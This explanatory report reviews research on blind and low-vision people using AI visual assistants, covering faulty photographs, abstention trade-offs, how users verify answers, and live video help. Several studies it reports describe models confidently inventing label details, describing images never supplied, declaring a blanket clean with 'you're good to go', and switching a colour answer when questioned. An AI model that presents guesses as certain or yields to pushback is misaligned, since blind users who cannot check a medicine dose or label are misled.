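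| Goal-oriented collaboration | Ask what the user wants to do, repeat it back and keep to what matters for it |
| Content quality guidance | Explain how to get a better picture, for example by turning a can slowly until a sound plays |
| Comprehensive information | Give a best effort with a caveat instead of leaving out whatever is uncertain |
| Contextual self-awareness | Act as an extra pair of eyes and adapt to what the user can already do and where they are |
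| Privacy protection | Warn that an address is in the picture and explain how to keep it out |
| Transparent uncertainty | State how confident it is and avoid sounding definite when it isn't |
| Graceful hand-off | Send the user to a person or another source when it can't help properly |

Seven of the nine behaviours come at least partly from the diaries and interviews. One participant, for example, called it "manipulative" when the app described a place as a "warm setting". The other two, privacy protection and graceful hand-off, come from earlier research, including studies of people who describe scenes to blind callers for a living. *From White Canes to Edge AI* recommends five of the same behaviours and argues that reliability now limits these assistants more than capability does.

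The team suggests that developers could train models on examples of good assistance, write the behaviours into an app's instructions or give users settings to adjust them. It has not yet tested an assistant that behaves this way, so nobody knows how many of the 122 false answers the behaviours would have prevented.

An assistant that makes a best effort at everything will refuse less often, but some of its extra answers will be wrong. Caveats are meant to make up for this, and there is some evidence that careful wording helps. *Understanding Blind People's Experiences with Computer-Generated Captions of Social Media Images* describes an online experiment with 100 blind or visually impaired people. When captions stressed how likely they were to be wrong, people were more inclined to blame a mismatch on a wrong caption than on missing details.

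A caveat is useful only if it appears more often on wrong answers than on right ones. VisionPal sounded confident about print it could not read, so a developer would have to fix that before adding caveats. In the team's own example, the assistant identifies a chocolate cake and tells the user to check the nutritional label for allergens. But a blind user would probably have to photograph the label and ask the app to read it, which was the task VisionPal did worst.

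For a medicine box, guidance on taking the picture and a hand-off to a person look more useful. Guidance could give the model a legible label, and a person can check the label independently. *Say It My Way* (2026), a study of how blind people direct these assistants, found that its participants already preferred a sighted person's confirmation or answers from several AI tools for reading medicine labels. Dey and colleagues add that a user can ask a relative who seems to have misread a label to look again, and the relative may admit to being unsure.

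## Poor photographs and answers that should have been withheld

An assistant can get a label wrong because the photograph is bad or because it misreads a clear one. In *It's trained by non-disabled people*, Garg, Morgan and colleagues (2025) separated these causes by testing four models on clear and faulty photographs taken by blind people. They also surveyed 86 blind and low-vision adults in the United States about taking such pictures.

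### Taking a photograph without seeing it

Sighted people check the screen before they take a photo and usually look at the result. A blind person photographing a tin may cut off half its name, capture the back of it, hold it too close for the camera to focus, or not notice that the room is dark. Labels on tins and bottles curve out of view, and shiny packaging reflects the light. Some of the survey's respondents had another disability that made it hard to hold the phone steady. One respondent said that many people blind from birth have no idea how to deal with photos.

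About two-thirds of the respondents who answered the question said that taking a good photo was the hardest part of the process. Most needed two or three photos to identify a product, and nearly half said it took two to four minutes. Only six were very or extremely confident that they would know why a photo had failed. All 86 respondents already used AI tools to describe images, and more than 80% had a degree, so people new to these tools may find taking photos harder. Some apps use beeps to help users aim the camera or warn them that a picture is unclear, but after a warning users often still have to work out whether the light, the angle or the distance was to blame.

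Even so, 45% of respondents mostly or almost always relied on AI alone to read medicine labels, and more than half rarely or never checked a product description with a sighted person. One respondent discovered a mistake only because a prescription was taking too long to finish, and confirmed it by calling the pharmacy. Medicine packaging is also hard to photograph. In a 2020 study by Davis, Xie and Gurari, cited by Garg and colleagues, only 46% of 265 photographs of it from blind people were legible.

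### Four models and 1,859 photographs

The test photographs came from VizWiz, a public collection of pictures and questions from blind people. Garg's team chose 729 clear photographs of products and 1,130 faulty ones. At least three of five paid reviewers could describe each picture, so the test left out photographs that most sighted people could not describe.

Each model wrote a caption for every photograph. The researchers counted a caption as correct only if it gave the right type of product, brand and variety, such as kidney beans, Great Value and light red. Four researchers checked all 7,436 captions by hand.

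| Fault in the photograph | Photographs | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Llama 3.2 90B | Molmo 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 729 | 98% | 96% | 86% | 87% |
| Blur only | 143 | 78% | 79% | 50% | 52% |
| Bad framing only | 250 | 84% | 76% | 56% | 50% |
| Rotation only | 55 | 89% | 87% | 71% | 35% |
| Blur and bad framing | 242 | 71% | 68% | 36% | 36% |
| Blur, bad framing and rotation | 132 | 64% | 65% | 27% | 16% |
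| All faulty photographs | 1,130 | 75% | 72% | 44% | 36% |

The two commercial models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini, almost always named the product correctly when the photograph was clear, but failed about a quarter of the time when it was faulty. Of the faulty photographs, 59% had more than one fault. Too few photographs were badly lit for the researchers to analyse darkness separately.

The errors varied in seriousness, since a caption counted as wrong whether it left out the product's variety or invented a different product. Garg and colleagues had also told the models to avoid vague language, which may have encouraged the models to guess. However, a caption could pass without mentioning ingredients or an expiry date, because the researchers often couldn't read those in the photographs either. The test was therefore easier than reading a dose.

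### How a model fills in a missing detail

A multimodal model answers with words that are likely given the picture and the question, so it can guess a hidden brand name or a blurred dose.

One photograph in Garg's test showed a 12-pack of Sprite Zero with the word "zero" visible and the brand name out of frame. GPT-4.1 called it Dr Pepper Zero, and the other three models called it Pepsi. Given a blurred photo of a can of kidney beans, Gemini described sliced strawberries in syrup, with a Dole logo and a picture of the fruit, none of which was on the can. A blind listener would probably take such details as a sign that the photo showed the label clearly.

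Small changes in a photograph can determine whether a model identifies a product. All four models failed to identify Mucinex, a cough medicine, from a blurred, sideways photograph of its box with half of the "M" out of frame. Three of the four named it from another blurred, sideways photograph that showed the whole "M".

Models can even describe pictures they never received. In one example from *MIRAGE* (2026), researchers asked models to name the celestial object in an image but attached no image. Gemini 3 Pro answered Mars and described its south polar ice cap. GPT-4.1 answered Saturn, citing its rings, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered the Moon.

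Guesses like these are often right. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) tested five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 4,751 questions about pictures, with the pictures removed. For 46% of the questions, at least one model answered correctly. Each model alone would have scored lower, and some questions were multiple choice, which makes guessing easier. A model can still do fairly well on familiar things without reading them, but the most likely dose of a medicine may not be the one on the box.

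### What abstaining means and what it costs

An assistant abstains when it declines to answer a question because the available evidence does not support an answer. Refusing to read a legible letter because it contains a salary is not abstention. An assistant abstains well if it declines the questions that cannot be answered from the photograph and answers the rest. Researchers measure this with recall, the share of unanswerable questions that the model declines, and precision, the share of declined questions that were in fact unanswerable.

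Suppose blind users photograph 100 medicine labels and ask for the dose, which is legible in 70 of the photographs and illegible in the other 30. The table compares three hypothetical assistants, and all its numbers are invented. The last two columns show effective reliability, a score that *Lost in Contrast* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) also uses. A right answer earns one point, a refusal earns nothing and a wrong answer incurs a penalty.

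| Invented assistant | Right | Wrong | Declined | Score if an error costs 1 | Score if an error costs 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers | 66 | 34 | 0 | 32 | −274 |
| Declines when the print looks unclear | 58 | 8 | 34 | 50 | −22 |
| Declines unless almost certain | 29 | 1 | 70 | 28 | 19 |

The assistant in the middle row declines 24 of the 30 illegible labels and 10 of the 70 legible ones. Its recall is 80% (24 of 30) and its precision is 71% (24 of 34). Compared with the assistant that always answers, it makes 26 fewer errors and gives eight fewer right answers. The most cautious assistant avoids another seven errors but gives 29 fewer right answers than the middle one, and it declines 40 of the 70 legible labels.

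Which assistant is best depends on how much harm an error does. On these numbers, the cautious assistant scores better if a wrong answer does more than about four times as much harm as a right answer does good. That could plausibly be true of a question about a medicine dose but not one about the flavour of a soup, so an assistant should ideally be readier to decline some questions than others. The score also doesn't count the inconvenience of a refusal. A blind user has to take another photograph, which may take another few minutes, and the refusal helps only if the next photograph is better or somebody else can read the label.

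### How often models decline

*Evaluating Multimodal Language Models as Visual Assistants for Visually Impaired Users* (Karamolegkou, Nikandrou and colleagues, 2025) contains the largest set of tests built around blind users' needs. The researchers first surveyed 106 people with visual impairments, 87% of whom used AI as a visual assistant or were willing to. Respondents complained most about inaccuracy and often said they struggled to verify answers. The researchers then tested 12 open models, which are published for others to run, on five kinds of task, though not every model did every task.

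| Task | Material | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Describing photographs | 500 VizWiz photographs, and 324 with cultural content | 71 to 81 on a 100-point measure of fit; 47 to 77 for cultural content |
| Answering questions about photographs | VizWiz questions in English, and 500 of them in 34 other languages | 40% to 76% in English; 17% to 45% in the other languages |
| Reading Braille in an image | Computer-made images of Braille sentences | One of eight models could do it |
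| Recognising objects in video | 1,036 clips that blind people recorded | 52% to 70% for everyday objects; 21% to 44% for assistive ones |
| Answering questions about video | 882 questions on 98 videos | 56% to 78% on colour, shape and number; 46% to 64% on position; 8% to 18% on things the video did not show |

When a video did not contain the answer to a question, the best of seven models said so less than a fifth of the time. One model answered "Amazon" when asked what a parcel said, although the video didn't show enough to tell. Telling the models to express uncertainty helped only a little, or made them decline questions that they could have answered. The two models with the best English scores on photographs had been trained on VizWiz material, so those scores may overstate their ability.

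Anders Søgaard, one of the study's authors, told Hildebrandt (2026), in *When AI sounds certain, blind users have to trust it*, that "the most difficult questions receive the most confident answers". The published scores partly support this, since the models nearly always answered when they should have declined. But the scores measure whether answers were right, not how confident they sounded. Hildebrandt's article mentions 13 models, while the paper mentions 12.

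Models seem able to detect more unanswerable questions than they decline to answer. He and Chen (2026), in *From Knowing to Abstaining*, wrote questions about ordinary photographs, and half of the questions could not be answered from the picture. When asked these questions directly, eight open models declined 11.4% of the unanswerable ones on average, and three closed commercial models declined 16.3%. When asked whether the picture contained enough information to answer, the open models identified 78.0% of the unanswerable questions and the closed models 94.9%.

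But the closed models also rejected 31.6% of the questions that were answerable from the picture, compared with 2% before. Someone with a clear photograph would have to retake it about a third of the time. In *Seeing Isn't Knowing* (2026), no model scored above 55% on both precision and recall for questions about partly hidden objects, so the invented assistant in the middle row above would have outperformed them all.

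The wording of the option to withhold an answer affects how often a model chooses it. *How Murky Before a VLM Knows It Cannot See?* (2026) tested small models on pictures of fog and murky water. In thick fog, one model chose "I cannot tell, the image is too unclear to decide" for 85% of questions, but only 53% when the option read "I don't know". Another model chose the longer option for 96% of questions about clear pictures.

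### Training models to decline

He and Chen suspect that training rewards models for producing an answer, an explanation similar to one suggested in the diary study. They found some evidence for this in the internal activity of two small models just before each answer, which a simple classifier could use to separate answerable from unanswerable questions with a score of about 91%. They then trained the models to commit to "answerable" or "unanswerable" before writing anything else. The smaller model's share of correct decisions rose from 57% to 86%, but on two other sets of questions it rose by only four or five points, to 57% and 55%, so the improvement barely carried over to unfamiliar material.

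Some methods for reducing hallucination make models worse at abstaining when they should. Zhang and colleagues studied one that compares the words a model would choose for the real photograph with those it would choose for a deliberately distorted copy, then favours the words that the real photograph supports. Distorting a picture makes the model more likely to answer "unknown", so the method penalises "unknown" even when it is the right answer. Nine models using this method abstained three times in 21,816 answers about photographs of food.

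Zhang and colleagues changed the calculation so that an instruction to abstain keeps its full effect. They tested the new version on 512 VizWiz questions from blind people, 166 of them unanswerable, and gave credit for both right answers and justified refusals. On average, it scored seven to eight points higher than the best rival method. The change requires access to the model's internal word scores, so an app developer who rents a commercial model generally couldn't make it.

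Developers could also use one model to grade another's answers, but the graders have the same weakness. *VIABLE* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) planted known faults in answers written for blind users and asked seven models to identify them. The best, GPT-5.4, found 52.6%. Even the strongest graders usually missed three types of fault, including failure to ask for clarification.

Garg and colleagues propose partial abstaining, in which the assistant reports what it can read and withholds the rest. For the can of beans, it might give the brand and say that the variety is too blurred to read. The user could then decide whether to take another photo. Many of the wrong captions in their test contained correct parts, but the assistant would have to identify which parts were correct, and nobody has yet shown that it can do this reliably with photographs taken by blind people.

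### Models of late 2026

Newer models handle some kinds of blur better. In *Seeing vs. Counting* (2026), Gemini 3.8 Flash copied out 167 of 170 clean diagrams exactly, 165 with mild artificial blur and 167 with stronger blur, but only 153 to 160 after heavy file compression. A flat diagram with even blur is easier to read than a shaken photograph of a tin, so these results don't show that the problem Garg's team measured has gone away.

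*Know When to Zoom* (Vohra and Xu, 2026) examines a fault that the user doesn't cause. Many AI services shrink a large photograph before the model receives it, which can erase small print. A typical phone photo is 4,000 pixels wide, and Claude's newer models receive it at 2,212. In a picture of about that size, Claude Sonnet 5.5 needed capital letters 6.5 pixels tall to read half of the test codes correctly, and Gemini 3.8 Flash needed 7.5. Two GPT-6 models, which by default don't shrink a picture of that size, needed between 4 and 6. Moving the phone closer makes the letters bigger, which helps as long as the label stays in focus.

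When the codes were far too small, none of the seven models read one correctly, and they almost never claimed to. But the codes were random characters, so the models had no likely answer to guess. Vohra and Xu also asked 601 multiple-choice questions about small objects in real photographs, with "not enough detail" as one of the options. When a detail had been lost, Claude and Gemini models said so about half the time. Gemini's models gave a confident wrong answer in 43% to 48% of these cases, and Claude's in 5% to 9%. Ordinary apps don't offer a "not enough detail" option, so their models may decline to answer less often.

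This test did not use photographs taken by blind people. Zhang and colleagues did, but they tested only open models. It is therefore still unknown how often the leading commercial models of late 2026 misread a medicine label in a blind person's blurred photograph.

Cropping can recover some of the lost detail without another photograph. When Vohra and Xu sent each picture as an overview with up to nine enlarged sections, accuracy rose by 11 to 15 points for Claude and Gemini. With Claude, sending the sections only after an unsure reply came within 1.4 points of the accuracy of sending them every time. An app could do this automatically and ask the user for a new picture only if the enlarged sections were also unreadable. This would work less well with Gemini, which usually gave its wrong answers with high confidence, so the app would not send the enlarged sections.

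## How blind people check an AI's answer

Assistants seldom withhold an answer when they should, so blind users have to catch many of the mistakes themselves. For *Misfitting With AI* (2024), Alharbi, Lor and colleagues asked 26 blind people in the United States how they do this. All but one were totally blind, and all used description apps at least once a week. All 26 used Seeing AI, which reads text and barcodes with older computer vision. Only seven used Be My AI, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4 and answered follow-up questions. Most of the errors they described therefore came from older tools, but people interviewed later described much the same checks.

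### Errors and everyday checks

Many of the errors involved the layout of a page. Seeing AI told one user that a paperwork deadline of "10/01", meaning 10 January, was 1 October. On the back of a brownie box, it mixed lines from the recipe and the nutrition table. It read forms aloud without mentioning the tick boxes or the blanks. Someone who photographed a Quran with Arabic and English side by side couldn't get the English read aloud. Another interviewee spent about six minutes finding the barcode on a product from a Mexican shop, and then the app didn't recognise it.

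The quickest check is to compare the answer with what the user already knows. Regular users who hear "dot corn" at the end of a web address understand it as "dot com". One interviewee asked Be My AI to describe a familiar bar and dismissed the answer because it named brands the bar didn't sell. An interviewee of Dey and colleagues knew the subject well enough to catch a wrong measurement, although the assistant had given no sign of doubt.

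Blind people can check an AI's answer against what they already know, but this fails when they know nothing that contradicts a wrong answer. In the study *Say It My Way*, 11 blind people used Be My AI in daily life and recorded 363 conversations. When the app misread the expiry date on a bag of salad as February 2024, the owner knew the salad couldn't be that old. But a few participants accepted wrong readings of microwave panels and washing machine knobs, which they had no easy way to test.

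Blind people can check some answers about objects by touch or hearing. Alharbi's interviewees shook cans to tell beans from tomatoes. When an app described a packet as possibly an ice pop, the packet's owner felt the cellophane and recognised corn on the cob. Another person rejected the description "light blue" for a shirt because the fabric felt like that of their lavender one. These checks work only when the possible items feel or sound different, and two strengths of the same tablet may come in identical boxes.

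A few people tested an answer by acting on it. One interviewee used Be My AI to read the extension number on a work phone, so that family could call it in an emergency, and then dialled the number. The call went to the school counsellor's line. Dialling the number carried almost no risk, but testing a medicine dose by taking it could be dangerous.

People usually saved sighted helpers for important matters, but they also asked in passing. One asked the driver on the way to university whether an app had the right colour for a shirt. Another doubted an app's description of a vending machine in a staff room, but a colleague confirmed it. Sighted help can also be useful beyond a single question. One interviewee's father showed them where to aim the camera on a utility bill so that it captured the amount due but not the account number. Some interviewees avoided using AI for things they couldn't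 check, such as stains on clothes.

### An experiment with fifteen groceries

Interviews capture only the errors that people noticed. Hong and Kacorri (2024), in *Understanding How Blind Users Handle Object Recognition Errors*, measured how many errors blind users miss. They sent 15 grocery items to the homes of 12 blind and low-vision people aged 32 to 70. Four were legally blind, which can include having some useful sight, and the others had at most some perception of light.

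The participants photographed each item with an app that the researchers had trained to recognise those 15 products. The app spoke a product name, or said "Don't know" if its confidence was low, and the participant then took another photo. After hearing a name, participants said whether they thought it was right and how sure they were. Everyone went through the items twice, making 30 judgements each. The app's accuracy was 76%.

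| What happened | Average per person | Person was certain or very certain |
|---|---|---|
| App right, person accepted the name | 21.83 | 90% |
| App wrong, person accepted the name | 3.67 | 84% |
| App wrong, person rejected the name | 3.17 | 76% |
| App right, person rejected the name | 0.83 | 40% |

On average, participants caught 49% of the errors and wrongly rejected fewer than one correct answer in 30. Based on the figures in the table, about 23% of the app's names were wrong, but only 14% of the names that people accepted were.

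People were almost as confident in the wrong names they accepted as in the right ones, so their confidence would have been a poor guide to which answers to recheck. Eight of the 12 disagreed that errors were hard to identify, though their results suggest the task was harder than they thought. In interviews before the experiment, participants discussed 20 cases of one person regularly using one app. In nine, the person never checked the results, and in six, the person said the app never made mistakes. "If it says it's a $5 bill, I believe it," one of them said.

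Participants didn't get better at catching errors with practice. They caught 51% the first time and 46% the second, a difference too small to mean much with 12 people. The second time, they took 4.2 seconds per judgement, down from 6.8, and were less sure of their judgements, whether the app was right or wrong. They were less sure partly because the app sometimes gave the same item a different name.

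Errors were easier to spot in the experiment than they would be at home, because the researchers told participants to look for mistakes and read out the 15 possible products at the start. But several products felt alike, such as Coca-Cola and Diet Coke, and people did better when the wrong name implied a different weight or texture. One participant noticed a mistake only when the app called two cans of flavoured water "apricot", although one had to be mango. The app gave only a product name. A current assistant adds a fluent description, which gives the user more details to test but also makes a wrong answer sound better supported.

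### How people think the tools work

How carefully people check an answer depends partly on what they think the tool is doing. For *I look at it as the king of knowledge* (2024), Adnin and Das interviewed 19 blind people who used Be My AI and chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini in early 2024. The interviewers avoided technical terms and asked participants to explain how the tools produced their answers, especially wrong or surprising ones.

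Most participants believed that the chatbots looked up answers on the internet, and one called ChatGPT "Google search on steroids". Some of them were using ChatGPT 3.5, which couldn't search the web. Others imagined a huge database of textbooks and web pages. One participant called ChatGPT "the king of knowledge" and thought there was no point in looking further if it had no answer. Only four described the chatbots as programs that predict likely words, and they had either programming experience or a partner in the technology industry.

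Most of the participants considered factual questions the safest to ask, as people would if they thought a chatbot looks up facts. People who believe this may also take a repeated answer as confirmation, since a database should return the same record each time. Many assistants now search the web, so the belief is more accurate than it was, but it can still mislead. One participant saw no need to check answers that cited a source, but Adnin and Das point to research showing that the sources chatbots cite often don't support the chatbots' claims.

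Poor design caused some of the misunderstandings. ChatGPT's buttons for rating an answer had no labels that a screen reader could read aloud, so many participants didn't know the buttons existed. They typed corrections into the conversation instead and assumed that the system would learn from them.

Adnin and Das found that four things influenced whether people checked an answer: its purpose, the harm an error could do, how easily they could check it, and how believable it sounded. These factors can conflict. A wrong dose can do serious harm, but it can also sound believable and be hard to check alone. Even participants who were wary of chatbots tended to trust Be My AI's picture descriptions, partly because they were detailed. Adnin and Das give heating times on food packets as an example of information that matters less than allergens or expiry dates, although undercooked food can also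 make someone ill.

### Where the checks fail

Checking an answer with a second app may not reveal an error, because both apps may run on the same model. In 2025, for example, both Be My AI and ChatGPT used GPT-4o, so a person who checked one against the other could have been asking the same model twice. Different models can also make the same mistake, as they did with Garg's photograph of Sprite Zero.

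Suppose two apps each misread 20% of medicine labels. If their errors are independent, and they give the same wrong dose half the time when both are wrong, they will agree on 66% of labels and about 3% of the agreed answers will be wrong. But if half of each app's errors come from the photograph and cause both apps to give the same wrong dose, about 13% of the agreed answers will be wrong. If both apps always give the same answer, 20% will be wrong, the same as with one app.

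When two apps disagree, the user knows that at least one is wrong but not which. One of Alharbi's interviewees photographed a room, and one app described a clock while another described a hat. The interviewee couldn't tell whether either was there. Another interviewee knew that Be My AI had listed the buttons on a grill in the wrong order, but couldn't check with Seeing AI because it didn't read symbols.

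A barcode is a better second source because the product name comes from a database, not from a model's reading of the picture. An interviewee in *Explainable AI for Blind and Low-Vision Users* scans the barcode on a can and then checks whether the AI's description matches. Scanning confirms what the product is, if it is in the database, but not a pharmacist's instructions on a label stuck to the box.

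The same paper describes someone who takes three or four pictures of an object from different angles and believes the answer if it stays the same. This guards against one bad angle, but not against a model that misreads the label the same way every time. It also takes effort. In *Say It My Way*, extra photographs solved 66% of the cases in which the first one had missed the information or left it unreadable. One participant still couldn't get a clear picture of a bottle after trying many angles and asking the AI for advice. Another gave up trying to read the instructions for a razor after three photographs, none of which showed the right part of the box.

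When Be My AI described a picture wrongly, all 19 of Adnin and Das's participants first suspected the image. The researchers had sent them a photograph of a man with a cane in one hand and a dog's lead in the other, and Be My AI kept swapping the two. One participant wondered whether uploading had reversed the picture, but it hadn't. Suspecting the photo is often reasonable, but someone who always does so may never learn what the model does badly.

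Some blind users check an answer by asking the assistant again. When one user asked "Are you sure that's a red shirt?", the assistant apologised and said that it was maroon. The user couldn't tell whether it had corrected a mistake or changed a correct answer because it was questioned. Asking for reasons can be more useful. When a participant told Be My AI to prove that the dog in a sample picture was a guide dog, it replied that it had assumed so because of the white cane, so the participant learned that the claim was a guess. But Be My AI also called a blind person's white cane a hiking pole, and repeated the mistake when the owner questioned it.

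A sighted helper who can see the object is usually the best check, but one has to be available and may see private papers. Relying on a helper also gives up some of the independence that the tool was supposed to provide. Adnin and Das found that participants accepted Be My AI's descriptions without asking anyone partly because they valued this independence. Only three of Hong and Kacorri's 12 participants asked people nearby to review their photographs, and one used a remote helper. Yet one participant recalled sighted people pointing out errors that she had missed. People who ask for help only when an answer seems odd will not ask about a wrong answer that sounds normal.

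### Showing where descriptions disagree

Some of Alharbi's interviewees wanted an app to report its confidence. One thought that a score of 80% would be a sign to find a human reader. Another objected that the app would only be rating itself, since it had nothing to compare its reading with. Comparing several models' answers gives the user a signal that doesn't depend on one model's rating of its own answer.

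In *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions*, Chen, Iyer and Pavel built and tested a system that compares AI descriptions of the same picture. The system has GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet describe the picture three times each. A fourth model splits the nine descriptions into separate facts and groups the ones about the same thing. It then writes a merged description, which might mention a side table, according to five of the descriptions, or a nightstand, according to one. It also writes a short summary of what the models agreed on, where they disagreed and what only one of them mentioned.

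Fifteen blind people who regularly used AI descriptions took part in the experiment. The researchers chose nine difficult pictures, including a map, a medicine bottle and a poorly framed photograph. Each participant received a single description for three of the pictures, a list of all nine descriptions for another three, and the merged description with its summary for the rest. They had up to four minutes per picture to point out claims that were false, impossible to verify from the picture or a matter of opinion. The researchers checked the factual claims against the pictures.

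| | One description | List of nine | Merged description and summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims flagged per picture | 0.53 | 2.24 | 2.62 |
| Factual claims flagged correctly | 18 | 69 | 91 |
| Factual claims flagged wrongly | 5 | 17 | 13 |
| Share of these flags that were correct | 78% | 80% | 88% |
| Average reliability rating, out of 7 | 5.78 | 4.76 | 3.93 |

Participants got better at pointing to doubtful claims, and they also trusted the descriptions less. The share of correct flags stayed about the same with the list and rose slightly with the merged description, whereas it should have fallen if the system had only made people suspicious.

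The size of the improvement is harder to judge. Nine descriptions probably contain more false claims than one, so people had more to find. The researchers counted the claims participants flagged but not the errors they missed, so the results don't show what share of the errors people caught. Because all the pictures were difficult, the lower ratings were probably deserved. Tests with everyday photographs that the models describe well would show whether the system also makes people distrust good answers. Even with the difficult pictures, one participant flagged a correct statement about Romania on the map because only some of the models had mentioned it.

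Comparing descriptions from several models can't reveal an error that they all make. People using the merged version raised 118 flags, 112 of them because the descriptions disagreed. With a single description, they relied on weaker clues, and 13 of their 24 flags were for missing detail. Some also distrusted words such as "appears to be". One participant thought a description of a chart was very reliable because it never said "perhaps", although it was among those with the most factual errors. Users can therefore trust a confident but wrong description more than one that admits uncertainty.

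Fourteen of the 15 participants preferred some form of comparison to a single description, and 11 ranked the short summary first. Most found the list of nine descriptions exhausting to follow with a screen reader, because they had to remember each one while listening to the next. The summary may also explain why disagreement helped here but only unsettled Hong and Kacorri's participants. It showed which detail was in doubt and which models supported each version, whereas a changed product name gave Hong and Kacorri's participants no basis for judging which name was right.

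When models disagree, a blind person can also learn which details to check by other means. One participant heard that some models described a medicine bottle as square and others as round, and said he could tell which by holding it. If the models also disagreed about the dose, he couldn't settle that by touch.

### Checking a spoken map by touch

Exploring a picture by touch can make people more sceptical. *Beyond Being Accurate* (2026), a paper on blind people who design three-dimensional objects, reports this result for ImageExplorer, an earlier system that let blind users explore a picture layer by layer with their fingers. Sceptical users still don't know which claims are wrong, so a more useful system would let them test a particular claim by touch.

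*I didn't know how to read a map, but now I can* describes TouchingSpace, a program that Liu, Dua and colleagues (2026) developed with a blind co-designer. It turns a laptop's trackpad into a map of the area within 400 metres of a chosen place. Each point on the trackpad always stands for the same point on the map. A hum grows louder as the finger approaches a building or street, and when the finger reaches it, the trackpad vibrates and the program speaks its name. The user can also hold down a key and ask a question aloud, which a Gemini model answers from the map data and, if necessary, a web search. If the model answers that the market lies to the east, the user can check by sliding a finger east.

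Before the study, the researchers tested the model on 393 questions, and 83% of its answers matched the map. It scored 95% or more on questions about direction and distance from the finger. Fourteen blind and low-vision people aged 23 to 81 then tried the program in sessions that averaged two hours. They practised on one map, then explored a place that interested them, with no set task.

Eight of the 14 participants checked something the assistant had told them by moving a finger, and ten asked the assistant about something they had found with a finger. One was told that a market lay to the east, swept a finger east until the program spoke the market's name, and asked which point the direction started from. Another estimated that two buildings were about a block apart and asked for the distance in feet. Each check took seconds and needed no other person, photograph or app.

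Five people got an answer that conflicted with what they already knew or had felt on the map. Four kept their own view, and the fifth doubted their own memory. One of the four had visited a shop that the assistant described as online only. Another had eaten at a restaurant and rejected the claim that its béchamel sauce was vegan. A third misunderstood a correct direction and trusted memories of walking there instead. These cases are too few to show whether people are good at judging when to overrule the assistant.

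The study didn't plant errors or compare the program with a spoken map, so it can't show whether touch helped people reject more wrong answers. It does show that people will use a check when it is quick. Three participants said at the end that they trusted the assistant as a whole because they had seen no mistakes. Another said the question of trust had never come up.

Users can't find every error in the map by touch, because the trackpad and the assistant's answers about location use the same data. If the data puts a pharmacy on the wrong side of the street, users will feel it there, and the answer will seem correct. They also can't check by touch what a café serves or when it closes. Participants suggested phoning the place or consulting another source for such claims. The assistant didn't indicate which of its answers users could check by touch.

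## Live voice assistants compared with sighted helpers

A sighted helper on a video call can keep watching while a blind person moves the phone, which an app that works from single photographs can't do. Companies now offer AI assistants that also use live video. Since December 2024, ChatGPT subscribers have been able to talk to the model while the phone's camera sends it pictures. In *(Computer) Vision in Action*, Rudaz, Nino Carreras and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds of help by filming one blind woman as she looked for a stain on her blanket, first with ChatGPT and then with a volunteer.

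### One blanket, two searches

The woman, whom the researchers call Laura, lives in Denmark and regularly uses language models, including at work. Shortly before the researchers arrived, she had spilled liquid from a water bottle on her bed and couldn't tell whether or where it had stained the blanket. She tried ChatGPT's voice mode with the camera on. When that failed, she opened Be My Eyes, an app that connects blind people with sighted volunteers by video call, and a volunteer helped her find the stain. Researchers call this remote sighted assistance.

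Two researchers filmed both searches with a camera in the corner of the room and a handheld one. The team chose the searches from four hours of video of Laura using various technologies because they showed patterns that recurred in two larger collections, one of 20 recordings of blind and sighted people examining objects together and one of 11 recordings of blind people using access technology. All five authors studied transcripts that time each pause to a tenth of a second and mark each movement of Laura's hand and phone. This method, conversation analysis, examines how each turn responds to what has just happened. It can show in detail how one search failed, but not how often such searches fail.

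### The search with ChatGPT

Laura had already explained the problem and asked ChatGPT once what it could see. She turned the phone towards the right side of the bed and asked, "what about over here?" She lowered the phone, asked whether a closer view helped, and pushed some clothes out of the picture. After 1.8 seconds, ChatGPT replied that it could see the area much closer and that it still looked clean, with no stains or marks. It ended with "you're good to go". While it was still speaking, Laura moved left and cleared away more clothes. Less than half a second after it finished, she asked about the new spot and held the phone still.

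The same cycle happened four times. Laura chose every camera position, and ChatGPT never asked her to move the phone or suggested where to look next. It also spoke only after she did. Most voice agents reply when the user talks and then fall silent, so a change in the picture can't prompt them to speak. If the stain had come into view while Laura was moving the phone between questions, ChatGPT could not have told her to stop.

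The wording "You're good to go" made things worse because it implied that the blanket was certainly clean. A model may also report no stain when the stain is out of the picture or too faint to make out. Laura kept searching because she knew she had spilled something, but someone checking a shirt before a job interview might have put it on.

### The search with a volunteer

The volunteer, whom the researchers call Morgan, started with almost the same report, that she could see the blanket but no stain. Then Laura's left hand came into the picture as she felt across the bed. Morgan told her to feel around and asked where she felt the stain, then broke off to say "wait" and asked her to back up a little. Laura took her hand out of the way. Moments later Morgan asked her to back up again and put her hand on the blanket, which gave Morgan a landmark in the picture.

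Morgan then told Laura to touch the phone's camera and put her hand on the bed directly beneath it, so Laura knew which part of the blanket Morgan was looking at. Morgan asked her to move her hand to the right and said "right there" when it reached the place. Laura scratched the blanket under her fingers, and Morgan confirmed that there was a little spot. Laura agreed that it was the stain she had been looking for.

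The two searches took about the same time and a similar number of turns, so Morgan didn't succeed by talking more. She treated "I don't see a stain" as a sign that she needed a better view. She never said she was unsure in the exchanges that Rudaz and colleagues transcribed, but by asking Laura to back up, she let her know that the picture wasn't good enough yet and how to fix it.

Some of the difference may have had other causes. ChatGPT always went first, so Laura had cleared away clothes and gone over part of the bed before she called Morgan. She was also used to working with Be My Eyes volunteers, but was trying out ChatGPT's camera feature. It is unclear whether the stain was ever in ChatGPT's picture. If it wasn't, ChatGPT needed to ask Laura to move the camera. But if the stain was visible, the model missed it, and camera guidance alone might not have helped.

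### Assistants that stay silent while the camera moves

*Probing the Gaps in ChatGPT Live Video Chat for Real-World Assistance* (Chang, Natalie and colleagues, 2025), a slightly larger study, found the same silence. Eight blind or low-vision people in the United States used ChatGPT's live video for nine tasks, such as finding an umbrella in a room, picking the chocolate bar with the most cocoa and working out how to tell a taxi driver where they were. Two researchers walked with them and stepped in when necessary.

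Laura got no requests to adjust the camera's view during her search, but ChatGPT did sometimes make them. When one man asked it to read a chocolate label, it told him to tilt the bar away from the light to reduce the glare, and then read it. But he had asked a question first. All eight participants tried to get ChatGPT to speak up without being asked when something came into view, and none succeeded.

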